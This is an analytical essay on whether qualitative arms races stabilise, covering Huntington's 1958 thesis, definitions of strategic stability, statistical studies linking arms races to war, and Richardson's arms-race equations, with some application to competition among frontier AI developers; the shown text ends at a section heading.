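# Qualitative arms races and AI competition: do they stabilise, and is there a threshold?

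## What is a qualitative arms race, and what counts as stability?

An arms race is a competition in which two rivals build up their military forces in response to each other. In a quantitative race, each side adds more of the weapons and troops it already has, while in a qualitative race, each side replaces its existing weapons with new and more effective kinds. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Arms Races* (1958) that qualitative races tend to leave the two sides roughly equal and are less likely than quantitative ones to end in war. Other theorists put less weight on the kind of weapon and more on whether the rivals accept the existing division of power and benefits between them. The question of whether qualitative races are stable has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because a few developers now compete to build ever more capable systems and many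 people describe that competition as an arms race.

Whether qualitative races stabilise depends largely on what "stabilise" means. A race can be stable in the sense that neither side would dare to attack, even while military budgets keep growing. And even if budgets are flat and both sides are cautious, the rivalry can still lead to war if one side expects to be much weaker in five years.

### When a build-up is a race

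Huntington defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions of states, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase is competitive only when each side sets its own forces by the other's, so each has to know roughly what the other has. A government that expands its forces only to help an industry or reduce unemployment is not in a race. Nor was the United States when its navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without reference to any other power. The two sides' weapons also have to bear on each other. A country with only a navy cannot race a country with only an army, but the weapons need not be alike, and one side can build submarines while the other builds destroyers to hunt them. Huntington regarded an apparent race among many powers as either no race at all or a sum of two-sided antagonisms.

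A state in an arms race can expand its existing forces or introduce new weapons. France did both in its rivalry with Britain. In 1841 it suddenly raised the number of its seamen almost to the British level, and in 1858 it laid down four ironclads, armoured warships that threatened to make wooden fleets obsolete. Most races mix the two, so how qualitative a race is is a matter of degree. According to Huntington, every race begins as a quantitative one, because the rivals state their aims as ratios, such as parity or a lead of three to two, and a new weapon changes what they count but not the ratio they want.

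Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, suggested that "arms race" is mainly a metaphor, and that the events it describes may not differ from ordinary peacetime defence preparation. He pointed to Soviet weapons programmes, which followed a five-year planning cycle and responded much more to the overall level of American defence effort than to particular American weapons. Yet the same essay grants that a race was under way, in which the United States had chosen to jog while the Soviet Union ran. Gray's point about loose reactions is still fair. Many theories of how arms races stabilise assume that each side responds fairly closely to the other's moves, and they apply less well if governments mostly follow their own plans.

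### Three things that "stable" can mean

Specialists in nuclear policy have used "strategic stability" for decades without agreeing on what it means. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three definitions identified by Edward Warner, an American negotiator on the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. The narrowest is that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. A broader one is that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations generally. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, uses the narrowest definition. It combines two conditions, although one can hold without the other, and it omits a third that matters a great deal when technology changes quickly.

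Race stability is the tendency of both sides' efforts to level off over the years instead of growing without limit. It differs from what Huntington called dynamic equilibrium, in which regular, expected increases keep the rivals' relative strength steady, because both sides can go on arming for decades in that condition. Acton defines arms race stability more narrowly, as the absence of an incentive for a state to expand its nuclear force out of fear that the opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A state that expanded its arsenal every year for prestige would still meet this definition.

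Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea at length in 1960. He observed that if one side's weapons can destroy the other's before launch, fear of an attack can push a government to attack even when it would much prefer peace. Cold War analysts built mathematical models of whether a first strike would pay. Acton accepts that such models capture something necessary, but points out that they leave out emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication because these were hard to quantify. He also thinks a frightened government is much more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt an all-out disarming attack. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling and the United States government valued stability but also wanted to use nuclear weapons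 for coercion.

A preventive motive is a reason for a state to fight or sabotage now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, ties the motive's strength to four expectations: how fast the state will decline militarily, how far behind it will end up, how likely a future war is, and how likely a war now is to bring victory with acceptable losses. The decline is relative, so a state whose forces are growing can still have a preventive motive if its adversary's are growing faster.

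Prevention is easy to confuse with pre-emption, which means striking first in a crisis because an attack seems imminent. A state that pre-empts may have wanted no war at all, whereas one that acts preventively does want war, at least in the sense that only enormous concessions would persuade it to hold off. Levy cites Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s as preventive. The distinction becomes less clear when a declining state has few years to find allies or rebuild its strength, because its position then more closely resembles that of a state expecting an attack.

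Earlier work summarised in Powell (2004) shows that a rapid shift in military power can lead to war when the rising state cannot commit to its future behaviour. The rising state can promise to treat the declining one well in order to avoid war, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is strong.

Acton would object to separating race stability from crisis stability so firmly, because he regards them as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 is an example, since it was partly a response to news that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike. Acton's account is persuasive for arming driven by this fear, but he says himself that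 it covers only that kind of arming, and rivals build weapons for many other reasons.

An invented case shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose two countries, North and South, each have 100 missiles in fixed silos. Both stopped building years ago, so the race has levelled off. Each missile carries ten warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. Either country can therefore fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of the other's, and still have 80 left. In a serious quarrel, each government would have to decide quickly whether the other was about to fire, because it could lose all its missiles if it waited too long.

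Now suppose both countries move their missiles to submarines that the other cannot find. Striking first no longer gains either side anything, because the victim can always retaliate (strategists call this a secure second strike), so the rivalry has crisis stability. It still lacks race stability if engineers on each side keep designing quieter boats and longer-range missiles, each government matches whatever the other builds, and both budgets rise by eight per cent a year with no end in sight.

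Finally, suppose that the budgets also flatten, and that North then learns that a small, cheap Southern laboratory is five years away from a sensor that can locate every submarine in the ocean. A surprise attack on South would still be suicidal today, but North has a strong reason to sabotage the laboratory, or to threaten war over it while its threats are still credible. An observer who tracked only missile counts and budgets would miss this danger, which comes from a new technology.

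### Why rivals arm, and when they stop

States that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978) describes this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

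The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attacking forces, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces one already has, which mostly affects crises. His article therefore already contains the distinction between race stability and crisis stability.

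A settled status quo is a distribution of power and benefits that the rivals accept, or no longer try to overturn. It need not be equal. From the mid-eighteenth century until the 1840s, France had a navy roughly two-thirds as strong as Britain's, and Huntington counted this among the most stable balances in history.

First-mover advantage is a lasting gain from reaching a capability first. It differs from the advantage of striking first because it requires no attack. A lead may not last. For example, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years.

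Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that when a state's surroundings require more arms, arming is its best policy, even after accounting for the risk that the build-up provokes a war. He regards a race as dangerous when a state arms although its situation does not call for it, and so makes itself less secure. On this view, an unstable race can still be the least bad choice for the states in it.

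### The developers of frontier AI

Frontier developers are the organisations, mostly companies but also state projects, that build the most capable AI systems or ones close to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They compete for the technical lead and for customers, investment, researchers and computing chips.

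States, above all the United States and China, also have a stake in the competition between AI firms. Governments regulate the firms, buy their products and care which country is ahead, and the American government has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips. Competition therefore takes place both between firms and between states. Firms that fall behind lose sales and perhaps investors, while states may fear for their security. The term "AI arms race" can refer to either kind of competition, but Huntington's definition, which refers to states and armaments, was written only for competition between states.

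### Thresholds

A threshold is the value of some quantity at which a race changes from stable to unstable. The literature describes several thresholds, which differ in the quantity involved and in the kind of stability they concern.

Jervis's argument implies a threshold for race stability at the point where offsetting a dollar of the opponent's attacking forces costs one dollar. If, for illustration, the offset costs 80 cents, a build-up of $100 million leads to a reply of $80 million, then one of $64 million, and so on, with total spending levelling off at $500 million. If it costs $1.20, each reply is larger than the one before, and the arithmetic sets no limit on the race. The equations of the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson treat this sort of reaction more generally. Jervis's argument also requires both states to be content with the status quo and reasonable in how much security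 they demand, which the example leaves out.

Crisis stability can depend on a different number, such as how many enemy missiles one missile can destroy. For North and South it was five, and any number above one gives the side that fires first an advantage in surviving missiles. This is why the US government's 2010 nuclear policy review favoured reducing its land-based missiles to one warhead each.

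When a state has preventive motives, the relevant quantity is often its rival's level of capability. Levy notes that a state may worry about an adversary reaching a critical level of strength even when it is in no danger of being overtaken soon, as Israel did about Iraq acquiring a nuclear capability. Powell (1996) looks instead at the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. In his formal model, war is least likely when the two distributions match, whether or not power is equal, and generally becomes more likely as the gap widens.

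A single quantity may also fail to divide good outcomes neatly from bad ones. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare first falls and then rises as offensive advantage increases, whereas most writers assume that it only falls. The states are still best off when defence is strong, but they are worst off somewhere in the middle.

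AI adds its own candidate, R&D feedback, which is the effect of AI systems on how fast developers produce better ones. Stronger feedback could make a laggard fall behind faster, and the rate of falling behind is one of Levy's four conditions for a strong preventive motive. It could do this without changing whether anyone would gain by striking first in a crisis.

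## Why did Huntington expect qualitative races to be safer, and do the data agree?

Huntington expected qualitative races to be safer for two reasons. He thought that war was most likely early in an arms race and just before one side overtook the other, and that new weapons kept returning the rivals to rough equality. Each claim is plausible, but together they seem to imply that a qualitative race never leaves its dangerous early phase. The evidence is also thinner than his essay suggests. Statistical studies link arms races to war, but nearly all of them measure military spending, which is a poor guide to whether the weapons were new.

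### When an arms race turns into a war

In Huntington's account, a race begins when one state (the challenger) stops accepting the existing balance of forces and starts building up its arms. The challenger almost always aims for parity or superiority, since a weaker power gains little by becoming slightly less weak. The danger is high when the other state decides how to respond, and again if it responds too late, after the challenger has reached its goal.

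The challenged state can look for allies or build at once to restore the old ratio, and neither makes war likely in itself. It can also attack while it is still ahead, or do nothing for some years and then try frantically to recover its position. Huntington thought these last two options made war virtually inevitable. Late rearmament looks like preparation for war, and a challenger that has just drawn level has a reason to fight before it falls behind again. His clearest example is the slow British and French response to German rearmament in the 1930s. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* gives a similar account, in which Hitler had accepted by 1939 that time was against him and risked a general war by attacking Poland.

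Huntington expected the danger to recede if the rivals got through this opening phase and the race settled into a dynamic equilibrium. The rivals' relative strength usually ends up between the old ratio and the one the challenger wanted. They may then settle their quarrel, or one may give up the race if losing it does not damage its vital interests. He warned that generalising was dangerous, but concluded that a sustained race was much more likely to end peacefully than in bloodshed.

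Huntington also imagined adding each state's grievances to its power, and expected war to be least likely when the two totals were about equal or when neither state had much to complain about. A strong, contented state can therefore coexist with a weak, resentful one. Equal power is safest only if grievances are equal too, and Huntington assumed they roughly were before he compared the two kinds of race. If the weaker state is in fact more resentful, a new technology that makes it as powerful as its rival could make war more likely, because its weakness had been offsetting its grievances.

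### Why new weapons should make a race safer

Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length and a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. In the marathon, the side with more money and determination eventually pulls ahead, and its rival rarely catches up. In a qualitative race, each new weapon reduces the value of everything the leader has accumulated. In 1908, for example, Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only twelve Dreadnoughts, the new all-big-gun battleships that now mattered most, to Germany's nine.

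Britain had built a clear lead in Dreadnoughts by 1912. Huntington argued that it could never have done so if Germany had introduced a still better type of ship in 1909, because the race would have started again with the new type. By this reasoning, faster innovation makes rivals more equal, since the race to build each new type is shorter and the leader has less time to build a lead.

The argument requires both sides to obtain each new weapon at about the same time, and Huntington believed that they nearly always did. Before the First World War, private arms firms sold their products to any government. Later, governments moved weapons research into secret laboratories, but separate groups of scientists working on the same problem still tended to find the same answer at about the same time. Slow manufacturing also helped the follower, because when a weapon takes several years to go from design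 to mass production, news of it leaks out and the rival can start its own programme before the leader has enough of the weapon to exploit its lead. The Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. Huntington regarded the longer American monopoly on the atomic bomb as a rare exception, because the United States had developed it for an earlier war against different enemies.

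He also thought qualitative races put less strain on domestic politics. A state that keeps adding soldiers and ships has to take more money and people from civilian life every year. To win support for this, its government stirs up hostility towards the rival, and eventually the public may find the strain of racing worse than the risk of war. In a qualitative race, the state mostly moves resources from old weapons to new ones. Scientists and specialised firms do the work, and most of the population need not be involved.

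Huntington supported this point with British naval budgets. Spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads replaced wooden battleships. It fell again, from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, the period he gave for the introduction of the Dreadnought, and estimates for shipbuilding and repairs dropped from £17.4 million to £14.3 million. He added that American military budgets fell considerably and then recovered only slightly between 1953 and 1956, as the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons.

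The choice of years favours Huntington's thesis in all three cases. Huntington listed 1859 as the first year of an invasion panic in England, so spending that year may have been unusually high. The Dreadnought figures begin before Admiral John Fisher proposed the ship in 1904, and they end just before Britain ordered four extra Dreadnoughts in 1909 out of fear of German construction. The American figures begin in the last year of the Korean War, when budgets would probably have fallen anyway. The figures show that a major change of weapons does not necessarily raise total spending, but they are poor evidence that the change kept spending down.

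Huntington also conceded that costs rise significantly when a state tries to keep both its old weapons and its new ones. The stronger side is tempted to do this because it has the most to lose when its existing forces become obsolete. The British navy kept building wooden battleships through 1860, despite warnings, and in 1861 made the largest request for timber in its history.

Huntington therefore wanted arms control treaties to limit numbers and leave innovation alone. A ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous", he wrote, if it led both sides to produce more aircraft and bases instead. If one side in a qualitative race stopped innovating and began to multiply its existing weapons, he would have taken that as a fairly clear sign that it intended to go to war soon.

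That last remark suggests a different explanation for the pattern. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors pointed out that a government planning to fight soon needs many weapons that work now, whereas a government expecting years of peace has time for long-range research. If they were right, quantitative races come before wars partly because leaders already intend to fight. The kind of race would then be a symptom of the danger, and persuading rivals to compete in quality would not necessarily make them safer.

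### A race that is always beginning

Huntington wrote that rapid innovation makes arms races "always beginning, never ending". He meant this as reassurance, because no one can build up a decisive lead in a race that keeps restarting. But he also held that a race is most dangerous at its beginning, so innovation would seem to keep renewing the danger of war.

Huntington could reply, based on his essay, that even if new weapons start a new technical race, they do not reset the rivals' political goals, including the ratio of strength each side wants. The opening of a race is dangerous largely because one state has just rejected the existing balance and the other must decide how to respond. A new missile introduced 20 years into a rivalry does not recreate that moment, since each government already knows what the other wants and how it tends to respond.

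This answers half of the problem well, but the other half is Huntington's claim that war becomes more likely just before superiority changes hands. That danger can arise even when no one's goals are new, and new weapons can create it repeatedly. Huntington also says that innovation favours the numerically weaker side, at least temporarily, and that a qualitative lead is always lost eventually. France, with the smaller navy, equalled or surpassed Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865. If every qualitative lead is temporary, whoever holds one has some motive for preventive war.

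Huntington would answer that equality deters war and that leads are too short to exploit. He thought the fear of a decisive breakthrough had "virtually no basis in recent experience". Yet he also described this fear as a continuing feature of arms races, and a government can act on a groundless fear.

Huntington also confused the size of leads with their frequency. Suppose the follower always needs one year to copy a new weapon. The rivals are then unequal for one year in ten if a new weapon appears every ten years, and half the time if one appears every two years. Each lead is probably smaller in the second case, because the leader has had less time to build its stock, but there are five times as many leads. Faster innovation makes the rivals equal for more of the time only if copying also gets faster.

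Huntington's optimism is therefore justified when the follower can copy a weapon faster than the leader can turn a prototype into a usable force, as was often the case with warships that took years to build in large numbers. When the leader is faster, each innovation can give it a chance to win a war that it knows will soon pass. Huntington largely assumed that the follower would be faster. Weapons in the 1950s were taking longer to produce relative to their useful lives, and he based a general argument about qualitative races on that trend.

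### Thirteen races

Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and his own time, and acknowledged that the selection might seem arbitrary. The 1987 editors added the labels in the third column below, drawing on the judgement of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others.

| Race | Years | Kind of race | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and England, naval | 1840–1866 | Quantitative, later qualitative | Petered out |
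| France and Germany, land | 1874–1894 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| England against France and Russia, naval | 1884–1904 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile, naval | 1890–1902 | Both | Arms control |
| England and Germany, naval | 1898–1912 | Quantitative, then qualitative | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1911–1914 | Quantitative | First World War |
| England and United States, naval | 1916–1930 | Both, later quantitative | Arms control |
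| Japan and United States, naval | 1916–1922 | Both | Arms control |
| France and Germany, land | 1934–1939 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany, land | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Germany and England, air | 1934–1939 | Both | Second World War |
| United States and Japan, naval | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States, nuclear | 1946– | Mainly qualitative | Still under way in 1987 |

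According to the editors, the five races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, the three that ended through arms control about 10, and the five that petered out about 20. Their table lists only four races that petered out, but the 20-year average is correct for those four. They saw these averages as some support for Huntington's claim that war becomes less likely as a race goes on.

The averages alone are very weak evidence, because war cuts a race short. Suppose every race has the same 5 per cent chance of war every year, and ends after 20 years if there is no war. The races that end in war would then last about nine years on average and the others 20, even though the yearly risk of war never changed.

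Counting wars per year of racing is more informative. By Huntington's dates, the races' first seven years add up to about 82 years, and all five races that ended in war did so in that period. The longer races add nearly 100 more years, up to 1987, without a war. If the danger were constant and the five outcomes independent, all five would fall in the early years only about 2 per cent of the time. This supports Huntington less strongly than it appears to, because four of the five races ended in the same world war and so are hardly independent. Counting two wars instead of five outcomes raises the figure to about 20 per cent. The seven-year dividing line was also chosen by looking at the results.

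Another possibility is that rivals with the worst quarrels fight early, so only the milder rivalries continue for decades. The danger would then appear to fall with time even if no individual race became safer.

The editors' labels also give Huntington some support. Of the twelve races that had ended, they called six purely quantitative, and four of those led to war. The other six had some qualitative element, and only the Anglo-German air race led to war. But with so few cases, assigning the labels at random would produce a split at least this favourable to Huntington about one time in eight. The editors also knew how each race had ended when they chose the labels. Even if they labelled carefully, a race that lasts 26 years has more time to produce a new weapon than one that war ends after three. Some races may therefore look quantitative because war cut them short.

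### A test on the superpowers

In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, Jennings (1974), a US Army colonel at the National War College, tested Huntington's argument on American and Soviet forces from 1945 to 1973. He counted a race as quantitative if one side's increases averaged at least 5 per cent a year for three years or more, and the other side made a matching increase within a year, plus any time needed to develop the weapons. He counted a race as qualitative if new weapons made their predecessors obsolete about every five years. This was a demanding standard, because revolutionary changes had come roughly every 10 or 20 years in the races before the Second World War.

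He examined defence spending, troop numbers and nuclear forces, leaving out half of the extra American cost of the Korean and Vietnam wars. By his measures, the superpowers ran an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and possibly a more moderate one from 1961 to 1968. He also counted six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in 28 years, and this rate of one every 4.7 years just meets his standard for a qualitative race. Both countries spent a smaller share of national output on defence after the mid-1950s than at the height of the Korean War, although absolute spending on both sides was about three times its 1947 low by the end of the period. The data therefore fit Huntington's claim about burdens fairly well if the burden is measured as a share of national output.

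Jennings also found that tension fell, with the proportion of Americans who viewed the Soviet Union favourably rising from 5 per cent in 1954 to 17 per cent in 1967 and 34 per cent in 1973. He concluded that the evidence gave Huntington qualified support, because a mainly qualitative race had accompanied rough parity and a more stable balance. He qualified it because the Soviet Union also had to worry about its border with China, and because each superpower had become vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons.

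Jennings's evidence seems too weak to give Huntington even qualified support. Jennings treated public fear as one of the signs of a quantitative race, so his method partly built in the connection he found between quantitative racing and fear. By his own account, the qualitative race in nuclear weapons ran through the whole period, including the early 1950s, when hydrogen bombs were beginning to replace atomic bombs and American fear of war was at its highest. Since innovation was present both when fear was high and when it was low, it cannot easily explain why fear declined. The rivalry also did not end in war, so it cannot show how races that end in war differ from those that don't.

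His study is more useful for showing how hard it is to separate quality from quantity. In the 1970s the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Jennings saw this mainly as a qualitative change, because it made most single-warhead missiles obsolescent, but he admitted it could equally count as a race in the number of warheads. He found no pure example of either kind of race. Every major invention started a smaller quantitative race in the new weapon, and the Soviet Union sometimes seemed to make up for lower quality with larger numbers.

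Gray doubted that arms races differ from ordinary defence preparation, which raises a more basic difficulty for any such test. Most wars are between states that already considered each other enemies, so we would expect military build-ups before many wars even if the build-ups did nothing to cause them. He also did not think that loose reactions were unique to the Cold War, because he found very little evidence that rivals in the Dreadnought era responded to each other's particular weapons either. If he was right, two countries can introduce new weapons in the same years without being in the kind of competition Huntington described.

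### Arms races and the escalation of disputes

Political scientists began to test the link between arms races and war on larger samples in the late 1970s. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) tested whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars after an arms race. To measure a race, he fitted a curve to each country's military spending to smooth out temporary jumps, then calculated how fast spending was growing before the dispute. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates to get a score. A high score was supposed to mean that both had been arming rapidly at the same time.

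Of 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes (4 per cent). Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an important early warning of escalation and might well play a central part in it.

Critics questioned both the index and the list of disputes. The index multiplies the two countries' growth rates, so a pair whose spending grows by 20 and 5 per cent scores the same as a pair growing by 10 per cent each, and a largely one-sided build-up can be counted as a race. In 1980 the political scientist Erich Weede objected that the study split each world war, which involved several major powers, into pairs of opponents and so turned one war into many cases. Pairs from the same war are not independent evidence, and neither, for the same reason, are the four races in Huntington's list that ended in 1939–41.

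Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised how Wallace had coded the cases and built the index, then tried to replicate the finding with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Most of the effect disappeared. Only 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12 per cent). A difference of that size would arise by chance about three times in ten. Diehl's sample contained 12 wars and Wallace's 26, which suggests that the original result depended strongly on how cases were counted.

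Both data sets were small, and the disagreement lasted until *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) compared different measures of an arms race across different sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made no substantial difference. In the comparison that applied Diehl's measure to all disputes involving major states, 26 per cent of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars (14 of 53), compared with 8 per cent of the others (17 of 204). This is about a threefold difference, whereas Wallace had found a nearly twentyfold one.

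The correlation is fairly solid, but its meaning is less clear. Critics said researchers still needed to establish whether arms races cause wars directly, contribute to them indirectly, or merely accompany them. They also wanted studies to include minor powers and rely less on military spending.

Studies that start from disputes leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether, so they miss the successes of deterrence. In 2005, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison instead looked for arms races within established rivalries, whether or not a dispute had followed, and still found that races were associated with a higher risk of both disputes and war. Rider, Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that the rivalry itself needed more attention, because a long history of hostility can produce both the arms race and the war. Their argument is close to Gray's objection, but they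 tested it with data.

Theresa Smith's 1980 work bears more directly on stability, because she asked whether unstable arms races in particular lead to war. Gray cited it for the modest conclusion that arms races preceded some wars and not others.

None of this work on disputes tests Huntington's main claim, because a measure based on spending cannot distinguish a state that buys 20 more of its old ships from one that buys ten of a better kind. Huntington expected a qualitative race to leave military budgets roughly flat. If he was right, a purely qualitative race would score close to zero on an index of spending growth, and researchers would misclassify it as no arms race. That group has low rates of war and might include some of the peaceful qualitative races he predicted, but the data cannot separate them from the rivals in the group that were not competing at all.

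The higher rates of war after rapid spending growth are consistent with Huntington's warning about quantitative races, but equally consistent with the simpler view that states spend more when they expect to fight. Of the studies described here, only Jennings's was designed to measure quality, and it covered one pair of countries that never went to war with each other. A proper test would need data on when each side introduced each new kind of weapon, how long the other side took to match it, and whether serious crises clustered in that interval.

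## Where do mathematical models put the line between stable and unstable races?

Researchers use mathematical models to try to work out whether a particular military build-up would level off, by specifying how strongly each side reacts to the other. Statistics on past disputes can't show this, though they can show that wars often follow build-ups. In the best-known model, a race levels off only if the restraint from cost outweighs the rivals' reactions to each other, and a new weapon can move a race across that line in either direction. Models of nuclear war use a separate line, based on whether each side has enough weapons to deter an attack, so a race can be safe by one standard and dangerous by the other.

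### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather forecasting. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model describes two countries with arms levels x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. They grow faster when the rival has more arms (ky) and more slowly when the country's own arms are a heavy burden (−ax). The constant g represents standing grievances, which would lead the country to arm even if neither side had any weapons. The second equation describes the second country in the same way.

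Suppose the second country's arms stay fixed for a while. The first country stops building when ax = ky + g, so each extra unit of y eventually adds k/a units to x. By the same reasoning, each extra unit of x eventually adds l/b units to y. An extra unit of arms in the second country therefore leads that country to add another kl/ab units once both have responded. If kl/ab is below one, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race levels off. If it is above one, each round is larger. The race is therefore stable only if ab is greater than kl.

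This is a more general form of the dollar-for-dollar threshold in Jervis's argument. Because only the product matters, the race can level off even if one country overreacts, as long as the other is restrained enough. For example, if one adds 1.2 units for each unit its rival has and the other adds 0.7, the product is 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1.

Setting both growth rates to zero gives the levels at which the race would stop:

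x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

If a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 1, then ab is 0.25, kl is 0.09, and both sides settle at 0.8/0.16 = 5. If k and l rise to 0.6, kl becomes 0.36 and the formula gives −10, which is not a possible level of arms. If both countries start from zero and time is in years, each then has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty, and these levels keep rising without limit.

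Grievance does not appear in the stability condition. Doubling g and h in the first example raises the level at which the two countries settle from 5 to 10.

Algebra gives an exact line between stable and unstable races, but that line would be hard to see in practice. In the table, a, b, g and h have the same values as above, and only the strength of the reaction changes.

| k and l | Arms after 10 years | Arms after 50 years | Final level |
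|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 9.5 | 39 | 100 |
| 0.51 | 10.5 | 65 | No limit |
| 0.60 | 17 | 1,474 | No limit |

After ten years, an observer could hardly distinguish the race at 0.49 from the one at 0.51, although only the race at 0.49 has a ceiling. That ceiling is 20 times the level of the first example, so the race is stable only in a formal sense.

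Richardson thought the warning sign was an accelerating race. In the first example, each country adds arms at a rate of 1 unit a year at the start and about 0.4 after five years, whereas with k and l at 0.6 the rate rises to about 1.6. Diehl (2020) points out in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War* that later researchers mostly measured how fast spending was growing and ignored whether the growth was accelerating. The statistical link between arms races and war is therefore weak evidence on whether races that are unstable in Richardson's sense are the dangerous ones.

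Three countries can be in an unstable race even when each pair of them would be stable alone, as the economist Ron Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. If a third identical country joins the two in the first example, each country reacts to two rivals, at 0.3 per rival. The total of 0.6 exceeds the restraint of 0.5, so all three arm without limit.

### What a new weapon does to the model

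Richardson's model assumes that a single number can describe each country's arms and that the coefficients never change. Scheffran (2020), in *Weather, War, and Chaos*, reports the objection that fixed coefficients leave no room for political decisions. Richardson knew this and called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theorists and those who model AI races instead treat arming as a choice.

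New weapons first undermine the assumption that a single number, x, can measure a country's arms. Britain's lead over Germany in 1908 was much larger in older battleships than in Dreadnoughts, so x depends on which ships are counted. Smith allows that x could measure quality, such as the accuracy of missiles. But if a country has more missiles than its rival but less accurate ones, calculating x still requires weighing number against accuracy, and each new weapon changes the weights.

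When a new weapon suddenly makes old stocks worthless, both sides return to the start of the curve. If k and l are 0.6 and this happens every ten years, neither country ever exceeds 17 units, even though the race is unstable and would have no ceiling if the weapons stayed the same. This is close to Huntington's description of qualitative races as always beginning. But the limit depends on both countries losing their old stocks at about the same time, and each build-up is still accelerating when the next weapon interrupts it.

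Gradual obsolescence can make the race stable. If 15 per cent of each stock becomes useless every year, this has the same effect as raising a and b from 0.5 to 0.65. That exceeds 0.6, so the race now levels off, at 20 units each. But the new weapons may also be more frightening than the old ones, and if that raises k and l to 0.7, the race is unstable again. Huntington's optimism depends on obsolescence having the larger effect, which the equations do not guarantee.

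Some inventions weaken the reaction instead. A country with its missiles hidden in submarines has less reason to match every missile its rival builds, so k and l should fall. A technology that speeds up its own production, as AI may do, would make a race less stable by offsetting the restraint in a and b. Smith cites the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who suggested in 1999 that some new military technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort buys more than the last. A race can then settle at any of several levels of arms, and arms control might move the rivals from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns also strengthen whoever already dominates a technology, which gives the weaker side a reason to compete with a different technology.

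A new weapon can also create a grievance. In a stable race this only raises the final level of arms, but in an unstable race it can decide whether the rivals arm or disarm. Richardson allowed g and h to be negative, for countries with some goodwill towards each other. With k and l at 0.6 and both grievances at −1, there is an unstable balance at 10 units each. Countries that start at 9 disarm completely in about 23 years, while those that start at 11 arm without limit. Anything that lifts both from 9 to 11, or turns their goodwill into grievance, starts a race. Richardson believed that the European powers had been in balance in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly milder race might have averted the First World War. Diehl doubts that historians would accept this.

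New weapons take years to detect, debate and build, but the original equations leave out these delays. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a delay to each government's response to both its rival's arms and its own costs. A race with ab greater than kl is then stable only if the delay is short enough. Under the paper's formula, the limit is just under two years for the first example above. Beyond that, any small difference between the countries grows into ever wider swings in which they take turns being ahead, because each government keeps correcting for a situation that no longer exists. Huntington, by contrast, thought slow production made races safer because it gave the follower time to catch up.

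Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond this limit peace is impossible even if both sides want it. Their model does not include the decision whether to fight, so their mathematics supports only the weaker claim that arms levels would not settle.

### How well the equations fit real races

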